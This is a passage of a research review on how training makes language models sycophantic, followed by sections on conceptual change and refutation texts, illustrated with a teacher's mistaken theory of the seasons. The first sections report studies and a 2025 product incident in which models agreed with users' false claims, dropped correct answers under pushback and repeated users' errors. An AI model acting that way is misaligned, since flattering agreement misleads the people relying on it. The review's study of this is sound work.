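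| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | Agreement after training, penalty weight 0.1 | Agreement after training, penalty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 65% | 23% |
| 60% | 94% | 27% |

The calculation assumes that all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another, that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, and that training reaches the ideal balance between reward and penalty. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The top row shows that the same process nearly eliminates agreement if raters slightly prefer correction.

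Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia drop the assumption of equal scores. In their analysis, the change in the probability of agreeing is

q − p = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here M₁ is the average of e^(r/w) over the starting model's agreeing replies, M₀ is the same average over its correcting replies, and Z is the average over all its replies. (The paper uses β for 1/w.) Agreement grows exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If the starting model almost never agrees with the falsehood, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify. Under the assumptions above, a model that agrees 1 per cent of the time before training reaches only about 7 per cent.

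Because M₁ and M₀ are averages of exponentials, a few replies with very high scores can dominate them when the penalty is weak. Agreement may therefore grow even when corrections score higher on average, if the highest-scoring replies endorse the distance theory.

The analysis also shows that the reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. When preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds, which lopsided comparisons affect more than close ones. Suppose an agreeing reply competes with ten corrections. It beats nine dull ones 60 per cent of the time and the tenth, a superb explanation, only 1 per cent of the time. The agreeing reply wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about minus 0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

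To test whether real reward models favour agreement or correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions and favoured the correcting replies on the rest. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies rose, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

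Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed results. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to give biased feedback on users' work and to repeat users' mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model markedly sycophantic. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

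OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. It also reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the effects worse.

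OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the user trial, which it later called the wrong decision.

Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the request, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suspect that this arrangement produces the most bias. The user trial relied on similar ratings, so it shared the weakness of the training signal it was supposed to check. A teacher's delight with a lesson on the distance theory would have counted in the update's favour in both training and the trial. The episode fits the amplification argument, but it does not show how much of the change came from user ratings. OpenAI calls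 its diagnosis an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Before training a base model on preferences, developers usually give it supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. If raters' preferences were the main source of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores, in per cent, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training.

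| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user or accepts their framing in advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score for agreement with users' opinions in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest single increase after fine-tuning came after preference training, when OLMo 3's developers trained it on tasks with checkable answers, without using raters, and its score rose by another 11.7 points.

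This is the most serious objection to blaming preferences, but it is not conclusive. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the same OLMo 3 model with a different test and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. The paper also shows that the model's preference data did not come directly from people. A GPT model chose the preferred replies in one part of the data, and another part paired replies from two other models, with the same model's reply always marked as better. When the researchers trained 15 models on such pairs, the more sycophantic the "better" model was relative to the "worse" one, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy even if no rater chose a reply because it was agreeable.

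The OLMo results, in either direction, are therefore weak evidence about human raters. Human preferences may also have entered through supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models wrote a sizeable part of the example replies used at that stage, and those models had already been through preference training. All three open models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

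Researchers disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models in 2023, but the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist could not reproduce this with OpenAI's base models. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up 59 to 78 per cent of their correct answers under pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which base models rarely abandoned a correct answer after a challenge with no supporting argument, while models with further training did so more often. The form of the objection may explain part of this conflict, because the users in Yang and colleagues' test went on to supply arguments and citations for the wrong answer, and the base models may simply have continued the text along the same lines.

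### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that a model can become more sycophantic without anyone comparing replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

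The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that the warm models made more errors than the originals, by 7.4 points on average. The difference was 7.6 points when the user stated no belief and 11.0 points when the user added a wrong one, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". Warmth training therefore made the models less accurate in general, and the user's false belief increased the difference by about 3.4 points.

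On questions with no emotional or other personal remarks, a stated belief widened the gap between warm and original models for GPT-4o, Qwen-32B and Llama-8B, but not for Llama-70B or Mistral-Small. Sadness had a clearer effect. When users said they were sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points even without a stated belief.

The researchers ran several checks on whether warmth was responsible:

- **General ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
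- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- **Cold training.** Three of the models, fine-tuned on the same conversations in a blunt, neutral style, ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer. Fine-tuning as such was not the problem.
- **Instructions.** Telling models to be warm, without retraining them, had weaker and less consistent effects. It even made Llama-70B more accurate on plain questions, from 78.1 to 82.5 per cent.

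These checks are strong evidence that the warm rewriting caused the errors, but they do not separate the effect of friendliness from the effects of other changes the rewriting made. The rewriting instructions asked GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, and a model trained on thousands of validating sentences may also start to validate the user's factual claims. The researchers suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns warmth from human text may become less honest. They also suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in the models' earlier training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all five models had already had other training before the researchers made them warmer.

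### Accepting what the user takes for granted

The teacher's lesson request presupposes the distance theory without claiming that it is true. Listeners normally accept what a speaker presupposes, which linguists call accommodation. If a colleague says that her sister arrives on Friday, nobody asks for proof that she has a sister. But people also remain somewhat vigilant, and would object to a presupposition that was clearly implausible. Sycophancy may arise partly because language models have learned to accommodate from human text without learning enough of this vigilance.

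This would explain several things that rater approval does not, including the behaviour of base models, which no rater has influenced. Yang and colleagues gave models statements loaded with assumptions and found that most already accepted the user's framing at high rates as base models, and that later training changed this little. Open validation of the user, by contrast, rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

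Accommodation also fits cases where the user shows no stake in the false claim. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to analyse famous poems and named the wrong poet in passing. The assistants could identify the real poet when asked, yet frequently repeated the user's mistake. In Tran's trivia experiment, the model abandoned far more correct answers when the user simply stated a wrong one than when the user also said that the model was mistaken. If the model gave way to avoid displeasing the user, it should have abandoned more correct answers when openly challenged. A wrong answer is easier to absorb when no challenge marks the point as disputed. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad describe a related possibility, that models give too much weight to whatever the user has said.

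Nobody designed these experiments to test accommodation, so their results are consistent with the account but don't confirm it. Raters might also like a lesson plan that doesn't correct the teacher's astronomy, in which case their approval would reinforce an existing habit. And accommodation does little to explain how a model responds to a user who replies only "I think that's wrong", since that reply contains no false claim about the world for the model to accept. Changing what raters reward might therefore produce an assistant that defends the tilt explanation when the teacher objects to it, but still writes the lesson on the distance theory when the teacher assumes it.

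## Conceptual change and cognitive conflict

Even after the assistant tells the teacher that distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons, notes that Earth is closest to the Sun in January and explains the tilt, the teacher still has to fit this into what they already believe. De Bruin (2019), in *Debunking myths in medical education*, points out that people find a correct idea harder to learn if they already have a wrong one than if they have none. Correcting a wrong idea means reorganising what the person knows, which takes more than "telling students how it is".

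### Four conditions for giving up an idea

The best-known account of this reorganisation is *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), in which Posner, Strike and colleagues drew on the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos had argued that scientists normally work within a set of central commitments, which they replace only when it keeps producing problems they cannot solve. Posner and colleagues thought that students learn in much the same way. Sometimes a student can fit new information into existing ideas, which they call assimilation. Often, though, the existing ideas are inadequate and the student has to replace or reorganise them, which they call accommodation. They argue that accommodation usually requires dissatisfaction with the old idea and a new idea that is intelligible, plausible and fruitful.

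Dissatisfaction means losing faith in the old idea, usually after it has failed to explain several puzzles. A teacher who has used the distance theory for twenty years without trouble has no reason to look for another, and a single date that doesn't fit the theory may not be reason enough.

A new idea is intelligible if the person can build a coherent picture from it, which takes more than knowing what the words mean. Posner and colleagues asked people to read an explanation of why two moving clocks disagree and then repeat it. A student new to relativity repeated it without hesitation but never compared it with her own attempt at the problem. A physics instructor gave a patchier summary because he had been looking for whatever would clarify his own ideas. Someone who can recite that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons may be in the same position as the student. To use the idea, they have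 to picture the axis pointing the same way all year, so that the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun in June and away from it in December.

Plausibility depends on whether the new idea seems able to solve the old one's problems and fits with what else the person knows. Physicists before the twentieth century resisted geologists' estimates of the Earth's age because they knew of no energy source that could have kept the Sun shining for so long. People can similarly doubt that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, since 23 degrees does not sound like enough to explain the difference between January and July. Some arithmetic helps with this doubt. Ignoring the atmosphere, level ground in London gets more than three times as much sunlight at noon in late June as in late December, and the day is about twice as long. The Earth's changing distance from the Sun makes only a 7 per cent difference,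 in the opposite direction.

A fruitful idea explains things beyond the original question. Earth's tilt also explains long summer evenings, the midnight sun and the mild seasons of the tropics, none of which the distance theory can explain. *The assimilation and accommodation of concepts in astronomy* describes lessons on the phases of the Moon that followed the four conditions. Students were meant to see that their new models were fruitful by using them to explain and predict observations.

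Posner and colleagues warn against reading the conditions as a sequence of steps. Learners accept part of a new idea, discover what it implies and often retreat, with "much fumbling about, many false starts and mistakes". Their evidence came from interviews with students and instructors in an introductory physics course that covered special relativity. One student, who was sure that time runs at the same rate everywhere, accepted that the clocks disagreed but kept her belief by comparing time to potential energy, whose value depends on where one sets the zero. A tutor on the course accepted that moving rods look shorter but treated this as a matter of perception. Both had fitted the new idea into their existing beliefs (assimilation) when they were supposed to revise those beliefs (accommodation), yet they might have passed a quick test.

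The interviews illustrate the theory more than they test it, because the researchers did not compare learners who met the conditions with learners who did not. At least one condition, that learners must understand a new idea before they accept it, may be too strict. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) cites a study in which many students adopted an account of heat and temperature that they could not apply, apparently because it saved effort. However, a teacher who must explain the seasons to a class needs to understand the explanation as well as accept it.

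### A theory, a category mistake or loose pieces

Researchers disagree about what a correction has to reorganise. *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* (Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak, 2019) describes two broad views. In one, a learner's ideas form something like a theory, and in the other, they are a loose collection of pieces. Stella Vosniadou and Michelene Chi developed different versions of the theory view, while Andrea diSessa is the main proponent of the second view, known as "knowledge in pieces".

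Vosniadou argues that specific misconceptions rest on a framework theory, a set of assumptions so basic that people seldom notice them. Her work with William Brewer on young children illustrates this. When children who think the Earth is flat hear from adults that it is round, some conclude that it is a disc, and some that there are two Earths, a flat one to live on and a round one in space. Others picture a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside. The hollow ball makes sense to a child who assumes that things always fall downwards, because people on the outside would drop off. A photograph showing that the Earth has no hole in the top would not change that assumption.

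If Vosniadou is right, a correction that contradicts only the conclusion will tend to produce a hybrid of the old belief and the new information. For example, an adult who assumes that warming depends only on distance from the heat source can hear that Earth's tilt causes the seasons and conclude that the tilt brings one hemisphere nearer the Sun. The correction would have to address that assumption, for instance by showing that tilting a card at a fixed distance from a lamp changes how much the lamp heats it.

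Chi traces the most stubborn misconceptions to category mistakes. Many learners treat heat and electric current as substances, though physicists treat them as processes. Someone who thinks of current as a substance expects a light bulb to use some of it up. Correcting such claims one by one achieves little, because the learner puts each new fact into the wrong category too. Chi proposes teaching the right category explicitly and then moving the concept into it. In 1993 Chinn and Brewer called this approach plausible but untested.

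The teacher's distance theory does not look like a category mistake, because distance and tilt are both facts about the Earth's position that affect how much sunlight reaches the ground. On Chi's account, it should therefore be easier to correct than the misconception about current, and it might be enough to say directly that the theory is false and then give the right cause.

According to diSessa, people pick up many small ideas from experience, such as that things get hotter nearer a fire, and assemble them into an explanation when someone asks for one. There may therefore be no theory to overturn. "Nearer is hotter" is true of fires and even of planets, but it is a mistake to use it to explain the seasons. A good correction would leave that idea in place and apply another familiar one, such as that the low evening Sun is weaker than the midday Sun. This account also predicts that people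 will be inconsistent. The same person might explain July's heat by distance from the Sun and, a few minutes later, explain a cool evening by the low Sun, without noticing that the Sun's height also explains the heat in July.

Asking several related questions can test whether a person's false beliefs form a coherent theory, but the results don't settle the matter. The eighth-graders Chi studied repeated the same false beliefs about blood circulation on different occasions, as one would expect if they held a theory. Brown and Clement, however, found that children applied one set of physical principles in outer space, another to falling objects and a third to objects on the ground. This looks like knowledge in pieces, although Chinn and Brewer interpret it as a way of protecting a theory by limiting where it applies.

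Whether a misconception is a theory or an improvised explanation probably differs from person to person. A graduate stopped by a film crew and asked about the seasons may well work out on the spot that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the sun. A teacher who has used that explanation in lessons and diagrams for twenty years has something much closer to a theory. An assistant could get some idea of which it is dealing with by asking the user why Australians have summer at Christmas.

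### Motives and identity

Posner and colleagues describe learning as a rational activity in which students judge ideas by the evidence. Later researchers objected to this account, as Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) recount in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*. In 1993 Paul Pintrich and colleagues labelled it "cold" conceptual change, and in 1998 Dole and Sinatra proposed a model in which emotions and attitudes can help or hinder conceptual change. Dissatisfaction with a belief may start with other people, as when a respected friend changes their mind about climate change. Someone who dislikes scientists may be slower to revise a belief about the climate, whatever the evidence.

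Posner and colleagues acknowledged that motives affect learning but deliberately left them aside, so the objection is partly about emphasis. The objection matters more for some beliefs than for others. Hardly anyone's politics or friendships depend on the theory that Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons. An account that leaves out motives may therefore describe most people's learning about the seasons well enough, but it is less convincing for beliefs about vaccines.

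Experiments that Chinn and Brewer review show that a personal stake can make people either harder or easier to convince. Sherman and Kunda had people read about research linking heavy caffeine use to a serious disease. Heavy users were less convinced than light users and found more fault with the methods. But Petty and Cacioppo found a different effect when they gave students arguments for stricter dormitory visiting rules, which the students opposed. The arguments had an effect only on those who thought the rules would apply at their own university, because the stake made them read more carefully. Chaiken had students read arguments that people need much less than eight hours' sleep. Those who expected to discuss the topic later with other students thought the arguments through more thoroughly, and were more convinced, than those who expected to discuss something else.

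The teacher has both kinds of stake. Admitting the error means admitting to years of wrong lessons, but the teacher will also have to defend the explanation in front of a class. An assistant can ease the embarrassment by mentioning that many Harvard graduates made the same mistake, without making the correction any less accurate.

### Old ideas that survive beside new ones

Posner and colleagues write of one concept replacing another, as if the old one then disappears. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) tested whether it does in *Ghosts of Theories Past* by asking 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false, as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the rest, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is not how things look from the ground. If learning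 science erased the earlier ideas, the conflicting statements should be no harder to judge than the others.

Statements that conflicted with intuition were harder in all ten fields tested. In astronomy, the students judged 83 per cent of the statements correctly when intuition agreed with science and 66 per cent when it did not, and they took about a quarter of a second longer when the two conflicted. They were slower on conflicting statements in every field, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Scientific American describes a larger study, with 150 students, that Shtulman and Valcarcel published in 2012. Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions".

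The slow answers could have other causes. Counterintuitive statements may be less familiar, and some students had probably never learned the science, since they judged only about half of the conflicting statements on mechanics and evolution correctly. But ignorance can't fully explain the delay, because it remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill had also found that Yale biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. Young children often deny that plants are alive, and decades of biology had apparently not completely removed that idea.

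If old ideas persist like this, a correction has succeeded when the person usually gives the new explanation, even if they still fall back on the distance theory when a pupil asks an unexpected question. How long the correction lasts is a separate question. With practice, the new explanation might become the person's quick answer. *From Knowledge to Intuition* (Schoenmakers and De Neys, 2026) describes a project that studies when this happens by taking two responses to each of a set of counterintuitive science statements.

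### Making the contradiction visible

None of these accounts explains how the process starts. The usual explanation is cognitive conflict, a person's awareness that evidence contradicts what they believe. A classroom method called predict-observe-explain is designed to produce this conflict. Students predict what will happen and say why, watch what does happen, and then try to explain any difference. The prediction comes first because students who haven't made one can see the result and feel that they expected it.

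For the seasons, the teacher would name the month when the Earth is nearest the Sun, presumably July, then look up the date and try to explain why it falls in January. Chinn and Brewer describe a similar chemistry lesson. The instructor, Hesse, hung two equal balls of steel wool on a balance and heated one with a burner. Most students predicted that the heated ball would become lighter, but it became heavier because hot iron combines with oxygen from the air. Several students accused Hesse of rigging the balance.

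This fits the argument of Posner and colleagues that an anomaly, a result that someone's ideas cannot explain, produces dissatisfaction only under demanding conditions. The person has to understand why the result is anomalous, believe that it needs reconciling with their own ideas, care about being consistent, and find that attempts to fit it in do not work. A reader can easily take in the January date as trivia, without connecting it to the heat of July.

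Researchers have used people's epistemic beliefs (their views about the nature of knowledge) to try to predict who is likely to respond to a contradiction, but the evidence is mixed. Yazbec and colleagues measured how far 157 college students saw knowledge as unstructured and as changeable. Neither belief directly affected how much the students gained from reading about common misconceptions, but the two beliefs and the style of the text interacted.

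### Seven responses to an anomaly

Chinn and Brewer collected examples from the history of science, psychology and education of people encountering evidence against their theories. They sorted the responses into seven types and argued that scientists and schoolchildren respond in fundamentally the same ways. The table applies their list to the seasons, with invented reactions from a teacher who has just read that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January.

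| Response | What the teacher might think |
|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | Nothing, having skipped to the lesson plan |
| Reject it | "That date must be a mistake." |
| Exclude it | "That's about orbits. I'm teaching weather." |
| Hold it in abeyance | "Odd. There's bound to be an explanation." |
| Reinterpret it | "The Earth must take six months to warm up." |
| Make a peripheral change | "Then it's the tilt that brings us nearer in July." |
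| Change the theory | "So distance isn't the cause." |

The teacher gives up the misconception only in the last response. The peripheral change is the hardest to detect, because the teacher now uses the right word and accepts the right date. Correcting it requires also pointing out that, although the tilt puts London about 2,500 miles nearer the Sun at noon in June than at noon in December, the Earth as a whole is about three million miles further away in June.

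All seven types occur in real lessons and experiments, though reports of students dismissing evidence as a fraud are rare. In a chemistry laboratory that Pickering and Monts studied, undergraduates got correct results that contradicted their beliefs, and 45 per cent of them said the results were wrong. Nearly half of that group gave only a vague reason or none. Lawson and Worsnop taught a three-week unit on evolution to classes in which more than half the students were creationists. The share who agreed that fossils were put on Earth to confuse people rose from 1 to 7 per cent. Chinn and Brewer suggest that some students had adopted this idea so they could accept the fossils and keep their creationism.

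Evidence against a belief sometimes strengthens it. One of Chinn and Brewer's participants read evidence against the theory that a meteor killed the dinosaurs, wrote "This further proves the meteor impact theory", and rated the theory as more believable than before. In a study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people read research that contradicted their view on whether the death penalty deters crime, and became less sure of their view. After they read a critique of the research, they were more convinced of their view than they had been at the start. Chinn and Brewer think that a reader who could have thought of the criticisms without help would have rejected the research immediately. Knowing more about a subject can therefore make a person harder to correct, because it gives them more ways to explain the evidence away.

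Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, found general support for the list of responses and added an eighth. The science educator Patrice Potvin later reviewed 86 studies of how learners respond to contradictory information. According to Research Outreach's *Conceptual change* (2022), he counted eleven responses, including being unaware of any contradiction and becoming less confident in a belief without abandoning it. All eleven, including changing the theory, occurred about equally often.

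Holding on to a belief despite an anomaly is often reasonable. Chinn and Brewer quote a physicist who estimates that scientists who dismiss every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95 per cent of the time. A physics student shouldn't abandon thermodynamics just because a newspaper reports a perpetual motion machine, and a teacher has some reason to doubt an unsupported claim from a chatbot. When a user objects to an assistant's answer, the assistant likewise has to judge whether the objection is a good reason to change it.

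It helps to use evidence that the person already believes. Dreyfus and colleagues interviewed students who thought that a cell membrane recognises what the cell needs and keeps everything else out. The interviewer pointed out that cells can be poisoned. The students knew this but had never connected it with membranes, and they revised their theories. Most teachers similarly know that Australians celebrate Christmas in summer, so if an assistant brings this up, they don't have to take its word for it.

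### What conflict achieves in the classroom

Limón (2001), in *On the cognitive conflict as an instructional strategy for conceptual change*, reviewed attempts to teach through cognitive conflict. Teachers or researchers usually find out what students think, confront them with information that contradicts it, and test them again. The results were inconsistent. Limón cites studies in which students encountered the contradiction but did not become dissatisfied with their ideas, and notes that the contradiction is often clear only to the teacher or experimenter.

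One of the more successful examples comes from Jensen and Finley, who taught evolution to 42 college students in a ten-week course. They first taught Lamarck's theory, which resembles what many students already believe, then the evidence against it, and then Darwin's theory. A third of the worst initial answers improved, and only 11 per cent of the final answers were worse than the initial ones. Students still did not give a strictly Darwinian answer to about half of the questions. As Limón reports it, the study compared the same students before and after the course, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the conflict rather than from several weeks of lessons about evolution.

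Limón's own experiments show that people can notice a contradiction without acting on it. She gave 30 history professors and 30 postgraduates evidence that conflicted with their solutions to a historical problem. Most of the postgraduates saw the contradiction and kept their ideas. The professors and some of the postgraduates broadened their explanations to include the new evidence, but nobody radically changed their original view. The experts benefited by giving richer answers, but the same response would be a poor outcome for someone whose original view was simply false.

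Limón and Carretero gave 189 secondary school students information about the origin of life. When the students saw only evidence that conflicted with their ideas, almost all of them noticed the contradiction. When that evidence was mixed with evidence that supported their ideas, the youngest students were the least likely to notice it. None of the groups changed their ideas in either case. Suppose a user believes that distance from the sun causes the seasons. An assistant that mentions that Earth is closest to the sun in January, but surrounds this fact with remarks about how distance does affect sunlight, may similarly hide the contradiction.

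Limón lists a 1993 paper by Barbara Guzzetti and Glass among those that count against cognitive conflict, while Danielson and colleagues cite a review that Guzzetti's group published the same year as evidence for refutation texts, which state a misconception, reject it and explain the correct idea. The two positions are compatible, because the success of texts that both contradict and explain is not evidence that contradiction alone would work.

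### Starting from a correct intuition

A teacher can also begin with something the student already understands correctly. John Clement developed this approach, known as bridging analogies, for topics such as the forces on a book lying on a table. Many students deny that the table pushes up on the book, but they readily accept that a compressed spring pushes back on a hand. The teacher moves from the spring to a book resting on foam, then to a book on a thin, flexible board, and finally to the table. Each case is close enough to the one before that the student can apply the same idea to it.

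An explanation of the seasons could start with a torch shining on a sheet of paper. From straight above, the torch makes a small bright circle, and tilting it spreads the light into a larger, dimmer oval. The explanation could then compare the midday Sun with the evening Sun, and the noon Sun in June with the noon Sun in December. Finally, a globe and a lamp can show why the noon Sun is higher in June. The person doesn't have to give up the idea that nearer things get hotter, which is an advantage if diSessa is right that intuitive knowledge is made of small pieces that people can reuse as they learn.

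Stavy's experiments, which Chinn and Brewer describe, support moving from a clear case to an unclear one. Students doubted that a liquid keeps its weight when it turns into a gas. Heating acetone, which gives off an invisible gas, did little to persuade them, but heating iodine, whose coloured vapour they could see staying in the tube, persuaded many more. Many of those who accepted the result for iodine then accepted it for acetone too.

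Analogies can also protect a misconception, as the comparison with potential energy did for the physics student. Explaining the tilt with the phrase "leans towards the Sun" may bring back the distance theory, because someone who leans towards a fire gets warmer by getting nearer to it. An analogy with a torch is safer because it keeps distance out of the comparison. Analogies do not entirely replace conflict. A person who follows every step may still need someone to point out that the result contradicts their earlier belief, or they may go on believing both.

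### Why people need a replacement

Conflict can make a person notice a problem and feel less sure, but it rarely does more if they have nothing to replace the old idea with, apparently because a bad explanation seems better than none. Klahr and Dunbar found that people trying to discover a rule were less likely to abandon a hypothesis that the evidence had refuted when they had no alternative.

Johsua and Dupin saw students resist contradictory evidence in a class on electric circuits. Most of the students thought that a bulb uses up some of the current passing through it. Their teacher put a meter on each side of the bulb, and the two readings were the same. Many students blamed the equipment (one said "the apparatus is bust"), and even large amounts of further evidence did not persuade them. They held out because they knew that batteries run down and thought this could happen only if less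 current came back than went out. They changed their minds when the teacher used an analogy to explain how a battery can lose energy while the current stays the same all the way round the circuit.

Watson and Konicek observed a fourth-grade class that believed sweaters produce heat. The children put thermometers inside sweaters for 15 minutes, then overnight, then with the sweaters sealed in plastic bags, and each time the thermometers stayed at room temperature. The children first said that they had not waited long enough and then that cold air was getting in. After several days they ran out of objections, and one of them wrote "I don't know why" in his journal. The conflicting results had weakened their old theory but had not given them a new one. The teacher then suggested that the heat might come from the person wearing the sweater, and after another round of experiments at least some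 of the children changed their theory.

Two studies of people's beliefs about how much water a submerged object displaces suggest that evidence corrects misconceptions more often when an explanation follows it. Rowell and Dawson showed contradictory evidence to 12 people who thought the amount depends on the object's weight, and 3 switched to the correct view that it depends on volume. Burbules and Linn let adolescents experiment, then told the correct principle to those who had not found it, and persuaded more than 70 per cent in a single session. The studies differed in other ways, so the explanation may not account for all of the difference in results, but the adolescents who were told the principle adopted it readily and could apply it to new problems.

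The distance theory is also useful to the person who holds it, because it explains why July is hot. If an assistant mentions only that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January, it takes that explanation away without replacing it, and the teacher may well return to the distance theory. Potvin thinks the learner should have an alternative idea, which he calls a "plan B", before encountering the contradiction. An assistant could apply this by first explaining how the angle of sunlight affects heating, and only then asking the teacher in which month the Earth is nearest the Sun.

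## Refutation texts

A refutation text states a misconception, says that it is false and explains the correct idea. Researchers usually compare it with an expository text, which explains the correct idea without mentioning the misconception. An assistant that tells the teacher the distance theory is wrong, and then explains the tilt, is writing a short refutation text, so these studies are directly relevant to how it should word the reply.

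### The same facts written two ways

A refutation of the distance theory might read:

> Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. This is false. The Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. In June the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes the ground there more steeply and the days are longer. In December the northern hemisphere leans away, and the southern hemisphere has summer.

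An ordinary explanation might read:

> The Earth travels round the Sun once a year on a slightly oval path. The Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. In June the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun, so the midday Sun is higher, its light strikes the ground more steeply and the days are longer. In December the northern hemisphere leans away, and the southern hemisphere has summer.

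The refutation opens with the teacher's own belief, while the explanation opens with a fact about the orbit and has no equivalent of "This is false." Both contain the same sentence about January, but in the refutation it is evidence against the distance theory, and in the explanation it is another detail about the orbit. Everything from "The tilt" onwards is identical. Someone with no view about the seasons would probably learn as much from either paragraph.

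A reader of either paragraph could still think that the tilt matters because it brings the north nearer the Sun, although the refutation makes this less likely. To rule it out, the refutation would need another sentence saying that the tilt matters because of the angle of the light, not distance.

### How the correct idea gains the upper hand

The main account of why refutation texts work is the Knowledge Revision Components framework, or KReC, which Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien published in 2014. KReC assumes that people never erase anything from long-term memory, which fits Shtulman and Valcarcel's evidence that old ideas survive beside new ones. But a correction can change which idea comes to mind. Butterfuss and Kendeou (2021), in *KReC-MD*, define knowledge revision as a gradual reduction in the misconception's activation, which is roughly how available it is at a given moment.

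For the teacher, the process would go like this:

1. The words "summer" and "nearest the Sun" bring the distance theory to mind, without any effort on the teacher's part.
2. The next sentences introduce the tilt while the distance theory is still active. This is co-activation, and it gives the teacher a chance to notice that the two ideas conflict.
3. The teacher links the new explanation to the old belief, so that remembering one tends to bring back the other.
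4. When a pupil later asks about summer, both ideas become active. The one with more connections gains activation at the other's expense.

The last step draws on Walter Kintsch's construction-integration model of reading. As Butterfuss and Kendeou describe it, a word first activates everything a reader associates with it, relevant or not. Activation then spreads along the links between ideas, and ideas with few links fade. In the teacher's memory, the distance theory is linked to fires, radiators, the oval diagram and twenty years of lessons. The tilt needs its own links, such as to the height of the midday Sun, long June evenings and Christmas on Australian beaches. A causal explanation can supply them, but the bare statement "it's the tilt" supplies hardly any.

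Some evidence fits this account. In *Comprehension and learning from refutation and expository texts* (2011), undergraduates read either a refutation text or an expository text about energy. Those who read the refutation remembered no more of the text, but they drew more inferences from it and learned more, as measured by a delayed test. One would expect this if refutation helps people connect ideas. In *Knowledge revision through the lenses of the three-pronged approach* (2019), Kendeou, Butterfuss and colleagues also found support for co-activation by having readers think aloud and measuring reading times.

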